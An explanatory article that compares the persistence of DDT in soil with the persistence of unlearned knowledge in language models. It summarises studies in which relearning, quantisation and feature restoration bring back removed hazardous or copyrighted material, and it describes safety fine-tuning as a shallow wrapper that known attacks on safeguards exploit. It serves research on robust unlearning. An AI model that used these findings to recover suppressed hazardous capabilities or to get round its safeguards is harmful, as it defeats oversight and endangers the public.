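If the total on the right is well below the amount applied, some of the label was not measured, and chemists cannot tell whether that part of the DDT was destroyed. Only the label recovered as carbon dioxide certainly came from destroyed DDT, because it shows that the DDT was mineralised, or broken down completely into simple substances. Schäffer and colleagues would also count carbon that microbes have built into their cells, if chemists have identified it.

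The label shows where a carbon atom is but not which molecule it belongs to. Carbon-14 in the bound residue could be in DDT, in DDE or in the protein of a dead bacterium. One check is to repeat the experiment in sterilised soil. If much less bound residue forms there, microbes probably helped make most of it in the living soil.

The sludge polymer study used this kind of label to follow the polymer for two and a half years. The table shows what percentages of the original label the researchers found using sodium hydroxide in the top five centimetres of soil.

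| Days after treatment | Extractable | Bound | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 8.0% | 106.1% |
| 365 | 83.4% | 10.8% | 94.2% |
| 913 | 63.9% | 8.7% | 72.6% |

The first total is above 100 percent, so the measurements can be off by several points. The extractable share fell by about a third while the bound share stayed at around 10 percent, so the missing polymer had not become locked away in the topsoil. Some of it could have moved deeper, so researchers also need to measure the gas and the soil below to determine whether it was destroyed.

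Far more DDT can disappear than is destroyed. Casey cites a 1987 experiment in which a white-rot fungus, growing in liquid, degraded 99 percent of the DDT in 60 days but turned only 13 percent of it into carbon dioxide. ATSDR describes another experiment in which researchers heated an acidic sandy soil containing labelled DDT to 45 °C for six hours a day and found no evaporation or mineralisation after six weeks.

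The method works only if the label is in the chemical from the start, so it can't be used on DDT that an aircraft sprayed in 1960. Researchers who study old pollution have to rely on indirect arguments. One example is *New Data Set of Polychlorinated Dibenzo-p-dioxin and Dibenzofuran Half-Lives*, a study of dioxins (toxic industrial by-products) in soil near a factory in Brescia, Italy. Dioxin levels fell during an 18-month experiment with plants, and the researchers had to consider whether the dioxins had merely become bound to the soil. They thought this unlikely because the dioxins had already had about 80 years to bind, and because the extraction with toluene was exhaustive. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than accounting for all the carbon.

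### What brings stored DDT back

Warmth and moisture make DDT evaporate from soil. In 1994 researchers measured how much DDT was still entering the air from a field where an experiment on it had begun in 1971. When they irrigated the soil, evaporation rose dramatically, especially of DDE, probably because more of it had dissolved in the soil water. They also found that cows in the area were getting DDT mainly from fodder on which evaporated DDT had settled. Irrigation can therefore lower the amount of DDT in a field partly by moving it elsewhere.

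DDT in sediment returns to the water when something stirs the mud. The Lauritzen Channel, on San Francisco Bay, lies beside the site of a former pesticide plant, and passing ships keep lifting DDT from the bottom into the water. In 2012 and 2013, the water between the grains of sediment contained about 10 to more than 1,000 nanograms per litre of DDT and its breakdown products, and the surface water contained about 0.1 to 10.

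Sediment can also release DDT without any ships. For about twenty years, until around 1970, a chemical company sent DDT waste through the sewers of Los Angeles County to the sea floor off Palos Verdes. Researchers later found that the DDT concentration in the water fell steeply with height above the bottom, as expected if the sediment was the source. Nineteen years after the closure of a waste pipe at a Norwegian lake, pike and perch there still had 5 to 10 times as much DDT as fish in uncontaminated lakes.

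Snow and ice collect pollutants from the air and can release them when they melt. Spagnesi, Gambaro and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Metallic, Industrial, and Pharmaceutical Emerging Contaminants*, expect a warming climate to speed this up. They cite measurements from the Nam Co basin in Tibet, where PFAS levels in meltwater were markedly higher during the melting season. The amount of DDT that ice releases would have to be measured separately. Ngara, Zeng and Zhang (2022), in *mibPOPdb*, add thawing permafrost and eroding soil to the list of sources. They include soil that erodes because of the weedkiller glyphosate, so using one pesticide can release another that was stored in the soil.

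Losing weight should raise the concentration of DDE in a person's remaining fat and blood. A person with 20 kilograms of body fat containing 300 nanograms of DDE per gram carries 6 milligrams in all. If this person loses 10 kilograms of fat and excretes none of the DDE, the concentration in the remaining fat doubles to 600 nanograms per gram. The concentration in the blood should roughly double too, because DDE divides between fat and blood in a fairly steady ratio. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and a real body would excrete a little DDE while losing the weight. The same reasoning applies to an animal that lives off its fat through the winter.

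### How DDT reaches the poles

ATSDR calls the repeated evaporation and settling of DDT "global distillation". DDT evaporates more slowly in cold places and tends to stay there, so over many cycles it accumulates in cold regions where nobody ever sprayed it.

DDT can travel long distances through the air even though its vapour has a half-life of 37 hours. About half of the DDT in the air is attached to particles, which largely protect it from the sunlight-driven reactions that destroy the vapour. DDT that settles on the ground is also protected until it evaporates again.

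Peat bogs preserve a record of air pollution because all their pollution comes from the air. Peat from across the middle latitudes of North America shows that DDT kept arriving after the US ban, at lower levels than in the 1960s. It could have come from countries that still used DDT or from old residues in American soil. Sediment from eight remote Canadian lakes contains less DDT the further north the lake is. In the mid-continent lakes, levels peaked in the late 1970s and 1980s, about 5 to 10 years later than in Lake Ontario.

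A lake can both absorb DDT from the air and release it. Researchers estimated that in 1994 the Great Lakes took in 148 kilograms of DDT and its breakdown products from the air, down from 278 in 1988, and that the lakes other than Huron released 14.3 kilograms of DDT into the air in 1994. The lakes were thus still accumulating DDT from the air more than twenty years after the ban. Xue, Abbatt and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Emissions and Atmospheric Chemistry*, expect winds to keep redistributing such pesticides around the world.

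### Destroying DDT

Incineration destroys DDT, leaving at most 100 grams of every tonne. But someone has to collect it first, which is practical for drums of old stock and much less practical for DDT spread through a forest.

Kolleberga, where workers dipped young trees in DDT, is one of more than 750 Swedish nurseries with contaminated soil. The usual remedy is to dig up the worst soil and take it to a landfill, which only moves the DDT. Another is to mix in biochar, a kind of charcoal that holds DDT so tightly that plants and worms take up less of it. Casey points out that biochar doesn't destroy the DDT either, and that the DDT could come loose later.

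Casey tested whether white-rot fungi could do better, using soil from Kolleberga.

| Setting | Duration | Change in DDT and its breakdown products |
|---|---|---|
| Petri dishes, 30 grams of soil each | 30 days | 69 to 80 percent less with the three best of five species |
| Buckets, 4.5 kilograms of soil each | 4 months | No significant reduction |
| Field plots, 2 by 2 metres | 6 weeks | No reduction |

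The buckets differed from the dishes in more than size. They contained used growing material from a mushroom farm, in which the fungus may already have been inactive. In the field, the fungi were alive, and one, the oyster mushroom, produced mushrooms. But its threads mostly stayed in the top two or three centimetres, and the old DDT was tightly bound to the soil. Many earlier successes with fungi came from experiments in liquid or in soil to which researchers had just added DDT.

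Even the result from the dishes needs some caution, because some of the missing 69 to 80 percent may have become bound residue or compounds that Casey did not measure. Casey extracted the soil thoroughly, with a solvent for 24 hours, but measured only DDT and its main breakdown products, ten compounds in all, and had no carbon label to trace the rest.

Casey also tried washing the DDT out of the soil with Tween 80, a detergent-like substance, and pumping the liquid through wood chips with fungus growing on them. After 28 days, the amount of DDT and its products in the soil had fallen from about 10,500 micrograms to 4,300, compared with 7,600 in a second reactor whose wood chips had no living fungus. This suggests that the fungus helped, although there was only one reactor of each kind. Washing also made the soil in the second reactor cleaner, even though there was no living fungus to destroy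 the DDT. In an open field, the same detergent might carry DDT into the groundwater.

### Three tests for a claim of removal

The chemists' methods suggest three tests for any claim that something has been removed, whether from a field or from an AI model.

Chemists can extract the sample again with a harsher method. If this recovers pollutant that a milder method missed, that pollutant had not been destroyed. Chemists first test the harsher method on samples whose contents they know, to make sure it doesn't create the pollutant itself.

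Chemists can change the soil's conditions and check whether any of the pollutant comes out. Researchers have done this with soil containing bound residues of the explosive TNT and of anthracene, a compound found in coal tar. They froze and thawed the soil, wetted and dried it, ground it up, washed it with hot or acidified water to imitate extreme rain, and added compost or fungi. Any residue released this way had not been destroyed. A test that releases nothing strengthens the case for removal but doesn't prove it, since Schäffer and colleagues warn that a failure to release residue is not conclusive evidence of a permanent bond.

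The third test is a full mass balance, which compares the amount of pollutant that went in with everything chemists can account for afterward. The first two tests can only reveal leftovers in the places and conditions that somebody thought to try, but in a full balance, a leftover that nobody looked for shows up as a gap in the total.

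## Can knowledge taken out by unlearning be brought back?

Knowledge removed by unlearning can usually be brought back. Researchers have adapted the chemists' first two tests to unlearned models. They change a model's circumstances or examine it more closely, then check whether the missing material reappears. Most unlearning methods fail at least one of these tests. Several methods from 2026 do much better, at least on the tests their developers tried.

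### How the main methods work

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods that represent the main approaches. Each adjusts the weights θ to minimize a loss, L(θ), which has one part for the forget set and one for the retain set.

Gradient difference minimises

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

L_forget and L_retain are averages of −log p over the two sets, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next word. The minus sign in front of L_forget makes the unwanted text less and less probable, while the second term keeps the model's predictions good on the retain set.

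But −log p has no upper limit. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, 4.6 when p is 0.01, and 9.2 when p is 0.0001. Training can therefore go on reducing the loss long after the model has stopped producing the text, and may wreck the rest of the model on the way. The danger is greatest with gradient ascent, which is the same method without the retain term. A gentler relative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), eases off as it succeeds. Its push against a passage is

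2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

times as strong as that of gradient ascent. Here p is the probability of the whole passage, p₀ is what that probability was before unlearning, and β is a setting. With β at 1, the push starts at full strength and has dropped to 2 percent by the time p is a hundredth of p₀.

Entropy maximisation minimises

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ)

L_uniform measures how far the model's predictions on forget examples are from a uniform distribution, in which every word is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the target probability for each is 1 in 100,000. Unlike gradient difference, this method has a natural end point, where the model guesses at random.

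Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way from a question to an answer. It minimises

L(θ) = L_misdirect(θ) + L_preserve(θ)

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the first term as the sum of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the words t of a forget example, where h(t) is the activation at word t, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push the activation along u. The later layers then receive roughly the same meaningless signal whatever the forget example is about. L_preserve keeps activations on the retain set close to what they were.

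Like the unlearning formulas given earlier, none of these losses has a term for the knowledge that remains in the weights. Even RMU specifies only the activations at certain layers, so a small change that diverts the model can be enough to satisfy it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path instead of reversing the original training, and that this leaves most of the model's internal representations intact.

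In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how sensitive a model's predictions on a body of text are to each weight, before and after unlearning. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, RMU shifted these sensitivities by 7 percent for hazardous text, 6 percent for harmless text from the same fields, and 0.2 percent for Wikipedia articles. RMU largely spared unrelated subjects but disturbed ordinary biology and computing nearly as much as the hazardous material. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large shift doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

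### Training on related text

Relearning is further training after which an unlearned model shows the lost capability again. If the new training text contains the lost material, the model may just be learning it anew from that text. Hu, Fu and colleagues therefore retrained models on text that did not contain the answers they tested for (*Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, 2025).

One experiment by Hu and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge of subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. They took Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model that had undergone unlearning, and trained it on general public information related to 15 of the questions. They then asked it 70 questions without the answer choices, and GPT-4 graded its answers from 1 to 10.

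| Unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These scores probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge came back. GPT-4 graded each answer for relevance, and an unlearned model may produce mostly garbled text, so part of the gain could come from the model writing fluently again.

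Recovered names are better evidence that knowledge survives unlearning. Hu and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, is credited with *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the small model Phi-1.5 gave the second title as "Tensor Law". The researchers then retrained it on questions and answers that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, and it produced *Le Petit Sultan* again. Nobody could have worked out that title from the retraining text, so it must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

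They did the same with the Harry Potter novels and Llama-2-7B. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After retraining on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger, it correctly named her.

Such recoveries succeeded more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, and less often as unlearning went on longer. On TOFU, the success rate also fell when retraining went beyond about 40 steps.

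### Sentence form

Hu and colleagues chose their retraining text by subject, and in a benchmark called BLUR, the texts closest in topic to the unlearned material brought back the most. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's sets of text differed in size. Models went through each set once, so they trained for more steps on the larger ones. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler, brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

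They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To test this, they made a Llama-2-7B model trained on all 200 TOFU authors unlearn ten of them, then tried to recover those ten authors' full names with two different retraining sets. One contained other facts about the same ten authors. The other asked for the full names of authors the model had not unlearned, using the same question pattern as the unlearned data, which identified each author by place and date of birth.

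To measure how similar two sentences are in form, Yoon and colleagues used

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other. "Lock" and "rock" differ by one edit in four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the unlearned questions, compared with 0.23 for the other facts about the ten authors.

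With all three unlearning methods tested, retraining on questions about other authors brought back more of the lost names than retraining on facts about the ten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions restored names within a few steps of retraining. The facts restored none, even after many steps, although some of them mentioned the ten authors by name.

Unlearning had apparently trained the model, in part, not to answer questions that began "What is the full name of the author born in". Training it to answer such questions about other people undid this, and the model could again give the unlearned names. Measurements inside the model fit this explanation, since training on similar sentences changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the unlearned sentences would have.

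Based on this finding, Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set into many different sentence forms before unlearning. Less of the removed knowledge came back afterwards, and unlearning took fewer steps and did less damage to the rest of the model. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, though, so sentence form may matter less for material that a model has learned from ordinary prose.

### Storing weights at lower precision

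Unlearned knowledge can also return without any training. Developers often round a finished model's weights to fewer digits so that it takes up less memory, which they call quantisation. With N bits per weight, a common method replaces each weight w by

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

The spacing Δ between permitted values is 16 times wider with 4 bits than with 8.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a block of weights whose largest value is 200. The permitted values are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.6 apart with 8. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both numbers round to 25, which erases the change. With 8 bits, they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives.

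Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly, because developers want to protect the model's other abilities. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE, a standard unlearning benchmark, uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while Meta trained Llama-3-8B at 0.0003.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the two MUSE collections, which are BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text.

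| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, no retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retain predictions held near the original's | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
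| NPO, retain predictions held near the original's | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Across the methods that use a retain set, the models kept an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. Two more elaborate rounding methods gave similar results on the news articles. More knowledge survived gradient difference than its lead over the other methods in the table suggests. On factual questions about the novels, its score rose from 2.9 to 33.7 at 4 bits, close to the original model's 36.8. None of the unwanted knowledge came back after gradient ascent without a retain set, but only because that method had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on material it was supposed to keep.

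This is strong evidence of suppression, because rounding adds no information. If a model recites a novel after its weights are rounded, the novel was in the weights beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also had the kind of control chemists ask for when a harsh extraction might create the compound it is meant to detect. The model retrained without the novels did not start reciting them at 4 bits, so the rounding had not created the text.

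One attempted remedy was a larger learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted text. This mostly stopped verbatim passages from returning when the model was compressed to 4 bits, but it was hard to tune. Combined with gradient difference, it cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

### What survives inside the model

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores a model's performance, and irreversible if it doesn't. They applied a hundred unlearning requests in a row to the open-weight model Yi-6B, covering scientific abstracts and computer code, and then retrained it. These are the results for unlearning by gradient ascent at three learning rates.

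| Learning rate | Accuracy on forget set: before, after unlearning, after retraining | Accuracy on retain set: before, after unlearning, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9%, 16.8%, 80.8% | 65.5%, 14.4%, 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed to have collapsed but recovered completely. Xu and colleagues compared the activation patterns in its layers before and after unlearning and found them largely preserved in cases like these. A small disturbance near the output layer can ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its internal workings intact. At the highest rate, the forgetting lasted, but the model lost nearly everything else too. This run fell far short of their definition of successful irreversible forgetting, which requires the damage to stay within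 the forget set.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a model's behaviour changes before its internal representations do. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued training on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sentences that used the other rules, but could still interpret those rules in context for orders of magnitude more training steps. The internal representations of those rules began to fade only after that, as random drift in the weights accumulated.

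Suppressing the behaviour took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while losing the representation took time proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes about ten times as long and loss of the representation about a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, without a forget set. If unlearning behaves the same way, the low learning rates that preserve a model's other abilities also preserve the unwanted knowledge.

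In image classifiers, researchers have restored internal features directly. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on a model that sorts pictures into ten classes, and had it unlearn one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, to find the features most specific to birds. They then set each feature j in the unlearned model to

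h_unlearned[j] + α(h_original[j] − h_unlearned[j])

With α at 1, this would restore the original value. Jang and colleagues used 10, which overshoots it considerably.

Unlearning by random labels, which trains the model on bird pictures with wrong names, reduced accuracy on birds to 0 percent. Restoring the features raised it to 100 percent. For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy after restoration passed 80 percent in at least one layer, both for birds and for gas pumps in a second collection of pictures. The clearest exception was a method that wipes some layers and retrains them, for which accuracy stayed at 0 percent.

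One of the eight, however, was retraining without any bird pictures, and restoration raised its score from 0 to more than 99 percent. Jang and colleagues think this happened because the retraining started from a model that had already learned about birds in pretraining. They may be right, but the restoration procedure also copies amplified bird features from the original model, so it could be supplying some of the knowledge it seems to recover. A high score after restoration is therefore weaker evidence of leftover knowledge here than in the 4-bit experiment, where the retrained model's score stayed low.

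### The strongest methods of 2026

Xiao and colleagues traced the ease of relearning to the directions in which activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are common to many kinds of text, while a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. The minor directions changed less in unlearning, but what change there was lasted better. With some simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derived the share of the change that T steps of retraining undo in direction k:

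recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ_k²T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations in that direction and c is a constant. The formula has the same form as the one for DDT's loss from soil, and the variance helps set the rate. If a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one, then when retraining has undone 90 percent of the change in the dominant direction, it has undone only about 2 percent in the minor one.

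Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. It works best with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the output of certain layers away from its original values, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) filters common directions out of the weight updates.

To test whether unlearned knowledge can be brought back, Xiao and colleagues used unlearning on a whole subject, then retrained the model on 80 percent of the forget set. They asked it questions about the other 20 percent, which they had chosen to overlap as little as possible with the retraining data. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

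| Subject and method | General knowledge after unlearning | Hazardous knowledge after unlearning | Hazardous knowledge after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity: MLP Breaking and CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Cybersecurity: the same with MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology: RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Biology: MLP Breaking and CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
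| Biology: the same with MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 65.1 percent on general knowledge, 57.6 on hazardous cybersecurity and 64.0 on hazardous biology. RMU seriously damaged the model's general knowledge, and retraining still restored most of what RMU had suppressed. The full combination reduced general knowledge very little, and the model was still close to guessing on biology after retraining. Much of this improvement comes from the earlier techniques, since adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining only from 54.6 to 53.9 percent. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the forgetting lasts at lower precision.

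Other methods also reduce relearning without stopping it. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO answered 26 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After retraining on 60 examples from the forget set, it answered 63 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent for a model with the paper's added protection. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that adding its technique to existing methods reduced recovery both after retraining on the unlearned material and after training on unrelated instructions.

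Several teams have worked on the 4-bit problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes it to unlearning that holds only for a narrow range of weight values, so slight rounding undoes it. The paper's method steers training towards wider ranges. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose forgetting lasted at both 8 and 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability.

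The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept verbatim recall of the Harry Potter novels at 0.9 out of 100 when the model was quantized to 4 bits, compared with 14 for a model retrained without the novels. This is lower than removal requires, which suggests that the method is partly suppressing guesses the retrained model would make.

A model can also rebuild a removed fact from others it still has. Suppose unlearning removes the fact that Anna is Clara's grandmother, but leaves the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and that Ben is Clara's father. The model can still work out how Anna and Clara are related. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes mapping such chains of reasoning, then unlearning enough of the supporting facts to break every chain while keeping as much other knowledge as possible. In this example, the model would also have to lose one of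 the two harmless facts about Ben.

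## Does safety fine-tuning remove anything from a model?

Safety fine-tuning seems to remove very little. It changes what a model does with its knowledge, but most of the knowledge stays in the weights. The clearest evidence comes from copyrighted books. One model could recite them before this kind of training and could hardly do so afterward, but it regained the ability after further training on other books. Later training seems to reduce models' factual recall somewhat, but nobody knows how much of that loss is permanent.

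### What the training rewards

The simplest kind of safety fine-tuning uses the same loss as refusal-based unlearning, −log p_θ(r | q), where q is now any request that the model should decline and r is the refusal. The loss is a sum with one term for each word of the refusal:

−log p_θ(r | q) = −Σ log p_θ(r_t | q, r_1, …, r_(t−1))

Suppose the refusal is "I can't help with that, because someone could get hurt." Before safety training, the model might give the opening "I can't" a probability of 0.001. Once those two words are in place, it might give the rest a probability of 0.1, because its pretraining text contained plenty of refusals. With these invented figures, the opening contributes 6.9 to the loss and the rest 2.3. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the opening likelier, since it accounts for three quarters of the total. The loss doesn't depend on whether the model could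 still have answered the request.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training changed the predictions of Llama and Gemma models most for the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a reply, and much less for later ones. Even models without safety training gave fewer harmful replies when the researchers began the reply with a refusal. The paper attributes the shallow effect to a training process that doesn't account for how far into a reply its changes reach. Several known ways of defeating safeguards exploit this shallowness.

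Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies likelier. A common objective is to maximise

average rating − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the old one's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The rating depends only on the reply, and the penalty discourages changes that don't raise the rating. Erasing knowledge from the model would therefore earn no extra reward and might well incur a penalty.

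Developers can make safety fine-tuning affect a model's predictions further into a reply. *FalseReject* (2025) trained models on structured reasoning about borderline requests, and their predictions still differed strongly from the base model's after the first five tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. Training changed its predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, but after the decision the predictions of the trained and untrained models gradually converged. Training that affects more of the reply may make a safeguard more robust without removing any of the knowledge it restricts.

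### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes three things fine-tuning might do to an unwanted capability: delete it, strengthen a different capability that takes its place, or add a small transformation on top, called a "wrapper", that changes the result. If f is the original capability and g the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), and f is still there.

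They tested this on small models that counted letters. In one experiment, they took a model that had learned in pretraining mainly to count the a's in a string and fine-tuned it to count b's. Every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than it had a's, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of the model's neurons, it could count a's again and got worse at counting b's. A simple statistical readout of the model's intermediate calculations could also recover the number of a's. The wrapper was less clear-cut at higher learning rates, and in some setups a higher rate changed the underlying calculation. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "rarely" alters the original capabilities.

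They then ran a test closer to ordinary language. They pretrained small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, and used three fine-tuning procedures to stop the twists. Finally, they retrained these models to write twists, and trained a control model that had never been shown a twist to do the same. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model, for fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates.

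| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering with randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering with "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never shown twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row offers the fairest comparison with the control, because both models started at 12 percent. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56 percent of its stories and the control in 31 percent. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The first and third procedures had not fully suppressed twists, so their quick recovery is weaker evidence. Almost all the percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may be based on only about 16 stories. The experiment supports the wrapper account, but it can't precisely measure how much capability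 was left.

### Refusals and stored facts

Later studies have looked for wrappers in larger models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after training that rewarded it for preferring non-toxic text. The training left the sets of weights that push GPT-2's output towards toxic words practically unchanged, and they could still produce toxic text. The rest of the model barely changed either, but many tiny changes together were enough to steer it away from toxic output.

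*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that the change fine-tuning made to the weights, ΔW, acted mainly on unsafe requests and hardly affected safe ones. Adding a larger multiple of ΔW could also strengthen a weak safeguard without hurting the model's performance on safe requests. Safety fine-tuning therefore looks more like an adjustable addition to the model than a deletion.

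Safety behaviour may depend on only a small part of a model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that traced it in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and another that attributed more than 90 percent of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5 percent of neurons.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared where models store facts before and after fine-tuning. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one piece of the model's internal activity with the corresponding piece from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If the answer moved towards "true", that location probably helped store or retrieve the fact. They repeated this across the model to map these locations.

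In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the maps from before and after fine-tuning correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, where 1 is a perfect match. Internal representations of facts transplanted from the original model into the fine-tuned one also nearly always worked. Transplants in the other direction often failed, so fine-tuning had added new representations while leaving the old ones usable. The internal direction associated with refusal, however, differed before and after fine-tuning.

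These were harmless facts about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Safety training might affect dangerous knowledge differently, although nothing in its objective gives a reason to expect that.

If the old knowledge is still there, old behaviour should return easily. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) tested this by saving a model at successive stages of fine-tuning. In every model and dataset tested, training a later version back towards the earlier one's behaviour gave a lower loss than training the earlier version towards the later one's. The paper calls this "elasticity". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats the proposed explanation that pretraining influences behaviour much more strongly because it uses far more text than safety training. It also notes that models trained on more safe examples started out better but deteriorated faster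 when trained in the opposite direction. A low training loss is only indirect evidence of stored knowledge, though, because it measures how easily outputs change.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a more direct definition of what a model contains. The hypothesis in their title is that models learn nearly everything in pretraining, and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. Critics have objected that many tasks need a lot of later training before performance stops improving. To make the disagreement precise, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define C(T) as the length of the shortest computer program that can do a task T to a given standard. C(T | θ) is the shortest length when the program can also use a model's weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is then

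I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

Nobody can calculate these shortest lengths exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. Getting the best performance from a model with only pretraining could take megabytes or gigabytes, and later training cut this by several orders of magnitude.

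The experiments covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, not safety, but the same definition applies to refusal training. Such training would make some tasks harder to elicit from a model, and C(T | θ) would measure how much harder. If C(T | θ) rose by a few kilobytes, the training would have suppressed the capability. Removal would require C(T | θ) to rise to its value for an oracle model, one trained without the relevant material.

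### What fine-tuning does lose

Some knowledge becomes harder to get out of a model after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches it to follow requests and usually includes safety fine-tuning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods. It counted the questions a model answered correctly before a stage of training but got wrong afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest in culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less, and many models improved at mathematics.

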